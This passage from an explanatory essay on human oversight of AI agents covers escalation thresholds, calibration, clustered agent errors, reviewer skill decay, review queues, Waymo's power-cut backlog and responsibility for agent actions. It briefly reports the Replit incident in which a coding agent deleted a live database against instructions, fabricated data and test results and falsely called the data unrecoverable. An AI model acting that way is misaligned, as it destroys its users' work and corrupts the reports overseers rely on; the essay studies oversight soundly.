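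Agents required to ask all their questions before they start would miss most of the gaps. When Claude had only the task description and not the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. Similarly, people handling invoices notice a discrepancy in a delivery record only once they open the record.

Training can improve how models ask questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones. Its questions and pass rate improved, and training on database tasks also helped with coding tasks. The evaluation used only 30 tasks of each kind, and the simulated colleague was always available, never annoyed and never wrong. Newer models may also do better than the four in the table.

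#### Agents that misjudge their own accuracy

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju more directly tested the decision to escalate. They gave eight models yes-or-no questions based on records of real human decisions, such as whether a guest cancelled a hotel booking or whether a lender approved a loan. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. In most runs, the model also received a statistic showing how accurate a prediction was likely to be.

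Each model had an estimated threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half of its cases. GPT-5-mini's was 53%, so it tended to act on predictions barely better than a coin toss. GPT-5-nano, from the same family, had a threshold of 91%. Two other models had estimated thresholds above 100%, so they tended to escalate even when the statistic indicated near-certainty. Neither size nor family predicted the threshold. A company that replaced one model with another could therefore change its escalation policy without meaning to.

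The models also misjudged their own accuracy when they had no statistic to rely on. They were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Averages can hide these errors. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the actual 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 percentage points too low on some loan applications and up to 27 points too high on some decisions about toxic comments.

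Telling a model how bad an error is compared with an escalation helps some models more than others. If an error is four times as bad, the model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly between acting and escalating in 62.0% of cases without this information and 63.9% with it. When it could also reason at length before answering, the figure rose to 78.8%. For GPT-5-mini, the information and longer reasoning together raised the figure from 64.7% to 87.1%.

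Fine-tuning Qwen to calculate the expected cost step by step brought it to 100%, even on a type of question it hadn't been trained on. But the calculation relied on the accuracy statistic. Without it, the model made up a figure and was right about 84% of the time. Few companies could supply such a statistic for each invoice.

The invoice example is also much more demanding than the experiment, because an error costs 1,250 times as much as a review, while the highest ratio in the fine-tuning data was 50. The agent would have to distinguish a 99.9% chance of being right from a 99.99% chance, and the company would need thousands of payments with known outcomes to check whether it could. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a similar threshold for an agent that passes tasks to a stronger model instead of a person, and in its simulations the method fails when the agent's estimates are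 badly calibrated. Confidence is therefore best used as one of several triggers for escalation.

### When to take control and when to hand it back

The escalation rule treats each action separately, but an agent's errors may come in clusters. If an agent misreads a delivery record, the mistake stays in the text the agent works from and can cause more errors. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) model this possibility and ask when a supervisor should take over an agent's whole task.

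Their model of errors is a Hawkes process, which seismologists also use for earthquakes and aftershocks. In simplified form, the expected rate of errors at time *t* is

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ φ(*t* − *s*)

where μ is the background rate and the sum runs over past errors, each of which happened at some time *s*. The function φ is the extra risk that a past error contributes, and it shrinks as the error recedes. The full model separates false beliefs from faulty actions and lets each raise the risk of the other. In one real session, a coding agent tried to open a script at the wrong location and later reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already inspected the code that contained it.

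The manager can use this idea to decide when to take control of invoice payments and when to return it. Suppose each of an agent's payments normally has a 0.05% chance of being wrong, which is too low to justify using the 90% reviewer. After someone catches an error, the chance jumps to 0.2%, and the extra risk halves every 30 minutes. The manager should then review all of that agent's payments until the chance falls back below 0.09%, which takes just under an hour.

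When a manager takes over from an agent, they have to stop other work and find out what the agent has been doing. Yan and colleagues include a fee for each switch, as well as the costs of human work and checking. In their simulations, higher fees made the supervisor stay longer in the mode the task had started in. A manager shouldn't take over for every small rise in risk or hand control back as soon as the risk drops.

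They trained a program to make these decisions in a simulated project, using a score that subtracts costs and risk from the project's benefits. When the agent started in control, the program scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 if the agent kept control throughout. When the person started in control, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 if the person kept control throughout. The units have no meaning outside the simulation, but the program sensibly gave people control more often when errors were more contagious. People were in control 0.9% of the time when errors were half as contagious as in the standard setting, 46.4% in the standard setting, and 73.6% when errors were 50% more contagious.

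The real data test a much narrower claim. Yan and colleagues labelled errors in 163 recorded sessions of coding agents and found that a model given the earlier errors predicted later ones better than a model without them. The test set contained only 52 errors. Clustering also doesn't prove that one error causes the next, because a difficult task could produce several errors independently. The cause may not matter much for deciding when to watch an agent more closely, since a cluster is a warning either way. But if the task causes the errors, the risk won't fade with time, and it would be a mistake to hand control back to the agent after an hour without errors.

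In a July 2025 incident at the software company Replit, cited by Yan and colleagues, a coding agent deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes, then wrongly reported that the data was unrecoverable. Before the deletion, it had fabricated data and test results. A supervisor who took control because of those fabrications might have prevented the deletion.

The model depends on two assumptions that a real supervisor can't rely on. The first is that the supervisor learns of each error promptly, which isn't true of confident errors that trigger nothing. The second is that the person who takes over is reliable, however long the agent has been running without them.

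### What exception-only work does to the person

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge challenged the assumption that operators are reliable in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without practice, and a machine usually needs help when something unusual has happened, so the operator needs more skill than before despite having had less practice. Bainbridge therefore argued that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

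She also warned that the problem could take a generation to appear, because the operators of her time had learned by controlling plants manually and their successors would not have that experience. The same could happen at the invoice company. Its manager may have paid invoices by hand for ten years, so she knows what a suspicious one looks like. A successor who has seen only exceptions may not know what a normal invoice looks like.

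In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested a related effect, the "out-of-the-loop" performance problem. People in their experiment did a navigation task with an expert system, an early kind of AI program, which then failed. Those who understood the situation less well took longer to make decisions after the failure. People who had kept more control over the task lost less of their understanding. Endsley and Kiris concluded that this loss most likely came from switching from actively working on the task to passively receiving information.

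In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three co-authors combined the results of 18 experiments on automation. More automation improved performance and reduced workload while the machine worked properly. When it failed, people with more automation performed worse and were less aware of the situation. The harm was most likely when automation went from helping people interpret information to choosing the action. AI agents are well past that point, since they usually both choose the action and carry it out.

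These results don't transfer directly to a payments department. In many of the older experiments, people had to regain control of something that was still moving, so a slow response was itself harmful. At a checkpoint, the payment is on hold, so the manager can spend 20 minutes understanding the case and the company loses only that time. Delay becomes dangerous if she has to stop an agent that is still acting, and in either case extra time can't replace knowledge she never acquired.

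### Does overseeing agents erode oversight?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make Bainbridge's problem worse. They summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Reliable oversight requires attention, an understanding of the situation, critical judgement and knowledge of the task.
2. Extended use of AI systems weakens all of these.
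3. Current agents are designed around the agent's own process and do little to counteract the loss.
4. Developers may train future models on the approvals of tired reviewers, which would reward proposals that are easy to approve.

The first step is hard to dispute. The evidence for the second comes from several kinds of work, and little of it concerns agents. Some experienced developers who supervise coding agents have told researchers that they trust an agent's plan to match what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Others have described the work as stultifying. These accounts suggest that people supervise agents poorly, but they aren't evidence that people used to do it better.

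Mitchell and colleagues also cite studies of chatbots. In some, people mistook fluent writing or the presence of citations for accuracy, and one found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. Writing an essay with a chatbot isn't the same as supervising an agent, and reduced connectivity during a task doesn't show a lasting loss of ability. The case for long-term decline therefore depends mostly on Bainbridge and later research on conventional automation. The inference is reasonable, but the paper has no new experiment. Testing it would require measuring how many planted errors people catch before and after months of supervising agents, and comparing them with people who kept doing the work themselves.

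The fourth step is a hypothesis. If training rewards a model for approval, and tired people approve confident summaries without reading them closely, training could favour confident summaries. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this could happen without anyone intending it. They connect it with evidence that people prefer chatbots that agree with them, but they don't present a case of the full cycle occurring with agents.

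They also answer two objections from people who expect the problem to go away. The first is that users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something to read, while an agent needs permission to act, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that better tools are necessary, but point out that explanations can be wrong and that few people read them closely.

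The phrase "oversight degrades the overseer" also combines two causes that need different remedies. Reading hundreds of prompts tires people within a session, and rest can help. Skills fade because people no longer do the work, which would happen even if nobody asked them to oversee anything. A human-as-reference design reduces the number of prompts but makes skill loss worse, because the person handles even fewer ordinary cases.

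#### What experienced users do

Anthropic's study offers some evidence that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts.

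Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users still supervise the agent, although they are no longer in the loop for each action.

Interruptions may also rise for less encouraging reasons. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent at a prompt instead of interrupting it, so switching off the prompts would raise interruptions even if the person were paying less attention. The people who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after 10. And an interruption isn't necessarily a caught error. Users interrupted to supply missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, but in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study doesn't measure how often people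 should have stepped in.

Claude Code also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were requests for approval. This fits the finding that Claude can sometimes recognise uncertainty, but Anthropic acknowledges that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

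The longer an agent runs before a developer returns to it, the more the developer has to catch up on. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and over 45 minutes by early January 2026.

### Keeping reviewers ready

Mitchell and colleagues list remedies from research on human–computer interaction and workplace fatigue, along with a few ideas of their own, but they don't measure how much any remedy improves the detection of agents' errors. Under the escalation rule, a remedy is worth its cost on a given case if *p* × *L* × the increase in *d* exceeds the increase in *c*. Suppose writing down a reason adds $2 to the cost of a review and raises the detection rate by 10 percentage points. For a payment with a possible loss of $5,000, this is worth $5 if the payment has a 1% chance of being wrong, but only 50 cents,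 less than it costs, if the chance is 0.1%.

**Practice cases** have the strongest argument because they measure the problem as well as treating it. The company mixes invoices it knows are wrong into the manager's queue and records whether she catches them. This also makes errors more common in the queue. If 100 real exceptions a week include one bad payment, adding nine planted ones raises the share of bad cases from 1% to about 9%. The software must block every planted payment from going out, and the fakes must be realistic enough that she can't learn to recognise them.

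Measuring a reviewer's detection rate takes time. If a reviewer caught 27 of 36 planted invoices in four weeks, the measured rate would be 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 86%. That range is still narrow enough to distinguish this reviewer from someone who catches one in seven. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed cases to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. If managers punished people for misses instead, reviewers might protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful, including legitimate payments.

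**Rotation** helps with fatigue, but it preserves skill only if it gives people practice at normal cases. Moving the manager from invoice exceptions to expense exceptions gives her a change but not that practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. Processing ordinary invoices by hand one morning a month would remind her what a normal one looks like. A drawback of rotation that they don't emphasise is that a new reviewer may not know that a supplier changed banks last month for a legitimate reason, or that its last delivery was faulty.

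**Requiring a reason before approval** is meant to make reviewers think before they click. In a stronger version, the reviewer records her own decision before she sees the agent's, so that the agent's can't influence her. This suits a disputed invoice, where she can examine the evidence first. It is harder with a shell command, because she has to judge the command itself. Either version can become a habit, with reviewers pasting "matches order" into the box every time. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users dislike designs that reduce overreliance, so some people would look for a way to switch the requirement off.

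Companies can watch for signs that reviewers are paying less attention, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. But a shorter review may only mean that the reviewer has become more skilled, and a reviewer who knows she is being timed can leave the window open while doing something else. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the data could also end up in her performance evaluation. Planted errors are a harder test to pass without paying attention, because the reviewer has to find them.

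## Latency, throughput and the cost of human time

Even a company with careful, well-trained reviewers may have too few of them. A shortage increases latency, the time one payment takes from proposal to decision, and reduces throughput, the number of payments the company completes in an hour. Hiring a second reviewer can double throughput, but it doesn't reduce the time it takes to read each invoice.

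### Waiting, reviewing and recovering context

Suppose an agent escalates the $14,000 invoice at 10:00. The manager is reconciling the month's accounts and doesn't look at the request until 10:08. She reads it for two minutes, approves it at 10:10 and needs until 10:15 to find her place in the accounts again.

The invoice waited for eight minutes, the review took two, and the manager spent another five getting back into her other work. Checking the ledger again before releasing the payment adds a little more time.

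Interrupting a supervisor less often can make requests wait longer. If the manager checked requests only once an hour, she would lose her place in her own work once an hour instead of at every request, but the average request would wait half an hour.

### Corrections that arrive too late

Delay does more damage inside a feedback loop, because the controller responds to a situation that has already changed. Suppose a thermostat set to 20°C receives temperature readings that are ten minutes old, and the boiler warms the room by 0.1°C a minute. When the room reaches 20°C, the thermostat still reads 19°C, so it keeps the boiler on for another ten minutes and the room reaches 21°C. If the room then cools by 0.05°C a minute, the thermostat restarts the boiler ten minutes late, at 19.5°C.

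The temperature keeps swinging between 19.5°C and 21°C, although the dial, the sensor and the boiler all work. A more powerful boiler would make the swings larger. If it heated the room at 0.2°C a minute, the temperature would reach 22°C.

The same thing can happen to a manager who wants to keep at least $500,000 in the company's account but sees a balance that is a day old. If the balance drops below the limit on Monday, the agents keep making payments until she finds out on Tuesday and stops them. If customers' payments restore the balance on Wednesday, she doesn't let the agents resume until Thursday.

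A blocking checkpoint avoids this problem for the action under review, because the agent waits for the answer. If agents keep working while a problem goes unnoticed, the damage depends on how fast they act:

actions taken before anyone notices = action rate × detection delay

Each invoice agent proposes a payment every two minutes. If one starts misreading invoices and somebody notices ten minutes later, it will have made five more payments.

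| Time until someone notices | Payments by one agent | Payments by all 40 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 | 200 |
| One hour | 30 | 1,200 |
| An eight-hour day | 240 | 9,600 |

If the fault affects only one in 100 of these payments, an hour's delay across all 40 agents leads to 12 bad payments. The delay lasts until the agents stop, which may be some time after someone sees the problem, as it was for Summer Yue.

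Halving the agents' speed reduces this exposure as much as noticing the problem in half the time, but it also halves throughput.

### How long a case waits

If reviewers spend 30 seconds on each payment, approving the 1,200 payments that arrive each hour takes ten hours of work. Ten reviewers would have a utilisation of 100%, meaning that incoming payments take up all their working time. Payments arrive at irregular intervals, and reviewers can't use a quiet minute to approve payments that haven't arrived yet, so with no spare time to catch up, the backlog from each busy spell remains.

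Now suppose the checker escalates 2% of payments. The manager receives 24 cases an hour and spends an average of two minutes on each, so her utilisation is 80%. She has 12 spare minutes an hour, but cases still have to wait when several arrive close together.

The simplest queueing model, called M/M/1, has one reviewer who takes cases in order of arrival. Cases arrive independently at a steady average rate. Review times vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones, and every case stays in the queue until the reviewer settles it. If *s* is the average review time and ρ is utilisation, the average time from arrival to decision is

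*s* ÷ (1 − ρ)

For the manager, this is 2 ÷ 0.2, or ten minutes, of which eight are waiting and two are review. The time rises steeply as she approaches full utilisation.

| Share escalated | Cases an hour | Utilisation | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 | 40% | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 2% | 24 | 80% | 10 minutes |
| 2.25% | 27 | 90% | 20 minutes |
| 2.4% | 28.8 | 96% | 50 minutes |
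| 3% | 36 | 120% | No limit |

At 3%, 36 cases arrive each hour and the manager can settle only 30. If the agents keep working while their cases wait, the backlog grows by six an hour and reaches 48 by the end of an eight-hour day. If each agent stopped until it had an answer, no more than 40 cases could wait at once, but only because the waiting agents would not be paying invoices.

One more escalation can add far more delay than the two minutes the manager spends on it. At 25 cases an hour instead of 24, the average time per case rises from 10 minutes to 12. Each hour's extra case therefore adds 60 minutes of total delay, 12 for itself and 48 across the other 24 cases. The escalation rule should include the delay to other cases in the cost of a review.

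A second reviewer sharing the queue would cut the average time from ten minutes to about two minutes and 24 seconds. Each reviewer would then be idle 60% of the time. The short wait depends on this idle time, although it would seem wasteful if judged by utilisation alone.

In the same model, if 12 people approved every payment, utilisation would be 83% and each payment would take about 37 seconds. If one person handled exceptions, the 24 payments escalated each hour would be delayed by ten minutes each, an average of 12 seconds across all 1,200 payments. The human-as-reference design therefore needs far fewer people and causes less delay overall, but the few suppliers whose invoices it escalates wait much longer.

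### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers have studied the same problem by asking how many machines one person can handle. In 2003, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich called this number "fan-out". They defined neglect time as how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time as how long a person then needs to get it going again. The formula is

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

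If an invoice agent needs 30 seconds of attention in every two minutes, one person can supervise four such agents (a fan-out of four), so 40 agents need ten people. If the agent escalates only one payment in 50, it needs two minutes of attention in every 100, and the fan-out rises to 50.

Adding ten more agents, for a total of 50, would put the manager at 100% utilisation, and cases would wait longer and longer. Fan-out is an upper limit, and a company that wants quick answers has to stay well below it.

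Time spent recovering context reduces the number of agents a manager can supervise. If she needs an extra minute to get back into each case, interaction time rises to three minutes and fan-out falls to 33. Her 40 agents would then put her at 120% utilisation, the same as if they had escalated 3% of payments. In 2008, Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell extended the fan-out formula to include the time machines spend waiting, including waits caused by an operator losing track of the situation.

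### The limit on speeding up a job

Faster agents don't help much if a person's part of the job takes as long as before. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the parts of a program that must run one after another limit the benefit of adding processors. If a human step takes a share *h* of the original time and agents do everything else *k* times faster, then

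speed-up = 1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*) ÷ *k*)

Suppose a clerk takes five minutes to process an invoice by hand, including 30 seconds for approval, so *h* is 0.1. Agents that do the rest ten times faster make the whole job 5.3 times faster. Agents that are 100 times faster make it 9.2 times faster, and even instant agents would make it only ten times faster.

If people review only 2% of invoices for two minutes each, human time averages 2.4 seconds per invoice and the limit rises to 125 times. But an escalated invoice still takes at least two minutes.

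A company can increase throughput by hiring more reviewers to approve different invoices at the same time. This doesn't shorten the review of any one invoice, and the company has to pay the additional reviewers.

### A company that ran short of reviewers

In practice, reviewers rarely let a queue grow indefinitely, and may instead approve work without comment or let some of it through unread. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of both among 802 developers at a mid-sized software company, followed from January 2024 to April 2026.

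In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the shared version.

Because the company didn't assign AI tools at random, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. This removes trends that affected everyone, but the result could still mislead if developers changed how they worked for another reason in the month they adopted AI.

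At the company He and colleagues studied, output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In their main estimate, they associate AI use with a rise of about 50% in a developer's output. Two stricter statistical methods gave weaker evidence of an increase. The company paid for unlimited use of the tools, so the gains may be larger than at a typical firm.

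Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The load on each reviewer therefore roughly doubled, and the pattern of reviews changed.

| Type of review | Earlier share of pull requests | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

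People still reviewed more code than before. If the earlier shares held in early 2025, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds. But the number no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

In 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests came to take at least 66 hours from first commit to merge, but this figure later fell. For pull requests with a written human comment, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The company became faster overall by merging more code without careful review.

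He et al. also compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones waited about 15% longer for a first human response and then took about 20% longer to merge or close. The second period includes the author's replies and revisions as well as the reviewer's reading. These comparisons can't rule out that developers used AI for harder changes.

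The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise, and authors were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but neither measure would reveal a security flaw that nobody had found or code that will be hard to maintain. If quality didn't fall, some of the earlier human review may have caught few bugs. That review may still have been useful, because developers also learn about each other's code by reviewing it.

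The evidence from public code is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI-related GitHub repositories from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The review rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few prolific contributors may account for much of it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

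### More output from fewer interruptions

According to Anthropic, Claude Code customers on its Team and Enterprise plans who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. That fits with approval prompts slowing agents down, but Anthropic gives no method for the comparison and didn't assign users to auto mode at random. Developers who were already producing more code may have been the first to switch it on.

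Even if auto mode caused the whole increase, somebody would have to review 25% more pull requests or let more of them through. At a company whose reviewers already work at 80% of capacity, the increase would bring them to 100%.

The time at which agents finish their work also affects how long it waits for review. Anthropic reports that Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs agents overnight that return finished pull requests by morning. If 24 changes were waiting at 9:00 and a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, the last review would finish at 13:00, however fast the agents had worked overnight.

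### What the reviewers cost

McKinsey estimated that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable run costs of a bank's AI customer-service agent, while AI providers' token charges made up 20 to 25%. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites the estimate in *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, published in The Business Times.

On those figures, halving the cost of oversight would cut the total by 35 to 37.5%, while halving the price of tokens would cut it by 10 to 12.5%. The estimate is second-hand and covers one kind of agent, and Pan doesn't explain how McKinsey calculated it. The human share could also be high because the model is cheap, rather than because the bank has too many reviewers.

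The balance may be different for coding agents. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer a month by April 2026, or roughly $19 for each pull request. At $100 an hour, a reviewer would have to spend almost 12 minutes on each pull request to cost as much as Claude Code.

Suppose a reviewer at the invoice company costs $60 an hour. Twelve people approving every payment would cost 60 cents a payment, while two people handling exceptions would cost 10 cents. If a wrong payment costs $5,000, full review would recover the extra 50 cents by preventing one more wrong payment per 10,000 payments. Whether it would do so depends on how many errors reviewers catch at that workload, and they may catch fewer as the prompts accumulate.

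### When the exceptions arrive together

All these calculations assume that cases arise independently, but exceptions often have a common cause. If they were independent, a manager who receives an average of 24 an hour would see 40 or more in only about one hour in 580.

Suppose a bank merger changes the account numbers on 100 invoices that arrive one morning. The checker escalates all of them to the manager, on top of the usual 24 cases an hour. She can settle 30 an hour, so the backlog shrinks by only six an hour and takes almost 17 working hours to clear. That is more than two working days, even though her utilisation averages only 88% over the 40-hour week.

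Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, had this problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Its cars normally drive themselves, and remote staff respond when a car sends a request for help. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these staff don't continuously monitor the cars, and the driving system can reject their advice.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles for each person, though not every vehicle is on the road at once. The ratio may have been different during the power cut two months earlier.

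The ratio also doesn't show how busy the staff are. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, states that seven companies, including Waymo, declined to disclose how often their vehicles receive help. If each request took 30 seconds, one person covering 43 vehicles would be fully occupied if each vehicle asked for help about every 21 minutes.

Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds between a car and its US centres, and 250 milliseconds for staff abroad. These figures measure only how long data takes to travel, not how long a car waits for a free person or how long that person takes to decide. Waymo has told Congress that its staff give guidance within seconds, but it reported response delays on the night of the power cut.

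Human responses must be accurate as well as fast. Senator Edward J. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

#### The San Francisco power cut

The power cut affected nearly a third of the city and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day. But requests rose sharply, a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

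The Voice of San Francisco reported that a Waymo manager later told city supervisors the cars had coped at first. As more cars met dark junctions in the evening, their requests increasingly overloaded the remote staff.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing with state regulators, includes figures that Waymo disclosed. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo cars operating in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. After 96% of these stops, the car eventually continued by itself. The "more than 1,500" in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) is approximately the number of stops, though the article gives it as the number of confused robotaxis. Waymo told KQED it knew of 62 cars that its roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve.

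The backlog also affected emergency services, which had no part in the cars' requests. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stalled car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late.

The cases also interfered with each other. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, pointed out that staff might have needed to free particular cars first. Taking requests in order of arrival, as in the simple queueing model, could leave someone trying to help a car that had nowhere to go. A slow response could also add to the workload, because each stopped car could delay others and generate more requests.

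Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. Stopping new trips reduced future demand but did not clear the cars already on the streets.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The two are hard to separate here, because the cars' software determined when to ask for help. A confirmation rule that produces a few requests from 50 cars can produce hundreds from 800. Waymo says it created the rule out of caution during early deployment and has since revised it to suit a larger fleet.

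#### Preparing for a surge

Waymo's main changes were to give cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively, and to improve staffing for major incidents. It told the supervisors that it can add remote staff when demand rises, but couldn't say how many it had added for surges.

Adding staff quickly can greatly shorten delays. At the invoice company, a second reviewer would cut the time needed to clear the backlog of 100 cases from almost 17 hours to under three. But the company would need someone who already knew the policy and could leave other work at short notice.

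The manager could also confirm once with the bank that the merger took place, then add the new account numbers to the approved list so the checker could release all the matching payments. That might take 20 minutes instead of 200. But one mistaken confirmation could send 100 payments to the wrong accounts, so this decision deserves more care than approving any single invoice.

The agents need a safe default until a person decides. Holding an invoice for a day usually does little harm, so the company can let a sudden backlog wait. A car that stops in a junction may block an ambulance, so Waymo needs either spare staff or a rule that gets the car off the road without them.

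## Who answers for an agent's action

If a manager wrongly confirms a bank merger and 100 payments go to the wrong accounts, the company knows who made the decision. But most wrong payments involve several parties who each played a smaller part, such as the clerk who approved the payment, the manager who wrote the policy, the company that chose the design, and the developer who supplied the agent. Calling any of them "responsible" can mean different things.

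### Four senses of responsibility

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) starts from a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who distinguished between causing an event, having duties that come with a role, and being liable to legal sanctions. A company that uses agents can ask four questions about each person. Did they help cause the outcome? Could they have prevented it, given their information, time and authority? Do they owe anyone an explanation? Can a court or regulator punish them or make them pay?

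Whether a person is responsible for an action often depends on what "responsible" means. A clerk who approves a forged bill helps cause the loss even if nobody could have spotted the forgery. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) imagines a panel that finds a hiring executive "responsible" for rejecting a candidate because of her ethnicity. The panel might mean that he deserves blame, that he has to explain the decision, or that the decision reflects his values.

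*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* treats causation as a necessary condition of legal liability, but *What's my role?* (2024) points out that a person can be vicariously responsible without having contributed at all. An employer, for instance, is often liable to outsiders for harm its employees do in the course of their work.

### One wrongly paid invoice

Suppose an approved supplier bills the company $8,000 for parts it never delivered and attaches a delivery note with a forged signature. The purchase order is genuine and the bank account is the one on file. An agent files the note as the delivery record and proposes the payment.

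If a person approves every payment, a clerk sees the supplier, the amount and the words "delivery record matched", and approves the payment. In the human-as-reference design, the checker allows the payment because the policy requires a delivery record but doesn't specify that it must come from the company's own warehouse. The company loses $8,000 either way. The supplier committed the fraud and is liable for it, but may have closed down by the time anyone notices, so the company also wants to know who on its own side answers for the payment.

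| | Helped cause it | Could have prevented it | Owes an explanation | Legally liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk who approves payments | Yes, but only if payments need his approval | Only if the request showed who supplied the note | For approving this payment | Seldom, if he acted honestly |
| Manager who wrote the policy | Yes, in both designs | Yes, by requiring a warehouse record | For the gap in the policy | Seldom, if she acted honestly |
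| Company that deploys the agents | Yes, in both designs | Yes, by testing them with forged notes | To its owners and auditors | Usually bears the loss |
| Developer of the agent | Yes, in both designs | Partly, by making the agent question such notes | For how the agent handles documents | Depends largely on the contract |

The liability column is only a rough guide because the law varies between countries, but a company usually can't avoid liability by blaming its software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

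When so many people contribute, each can reasonably say that another was responsible. *What's my role?* mentions that organisations can leave duties unassigned, assign them twice or fail to communicate them. Any of these failures could have led to this payment. Perhaps nobody had the job of checking where delivery notes came from. Perhaps the clerk and the warehouse both had it, and each relied on the other. Or perhaps the manager gave it to the clerk but never told him.

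When a policy and a checker replace approvals, the person closest to a mistake shifts from the clerk, who approved the payment seconds before the money left, to the manager, who may have written the faulty clause a year earlier. She is less connected to this particular payment than the clerk was, but she had far more opportunity to prevent the mistake.

#### The record each design leaves

An approval records who let a payment through and when, but not why. A clerk who approves 100 payments an hour handles about 16,000 a month, and he is unlikely to remember a particular one when an auditor asks about it months later. The company can improve the record by saving each request exactly as he saw it. If a payment causes a loss and his screen didn't show that the delivery note came from the supplier, he had little chance of preventing it.

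Under the human-as-reference design, the record of a payment can include the version of the policy in force, the documents the agent relied on, the checker's verdict and the tool call that released the money. No person appears in that record, so the company has to work back from the policy to whoever approved its wording. If employees edit the policy without recording their changes, the company can trace the payment to the policy file but not to a person.

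With a proper version history, the company can see who accepted the clause and when. It can also retest the same invoice under a corrected policy to confirm that the checker would now block it, but it can't rerun the clerk's decision this way. If the checker is a language model, the company should keep the documents as well as the model's explanation, which may not give the real reason for the verdict.

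### Does a named approver secure accountability?

A company might want a person's name on every payment even if that person catches few errors. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Every payment carries the name of the person who approved it.
2. That person could have refused it.
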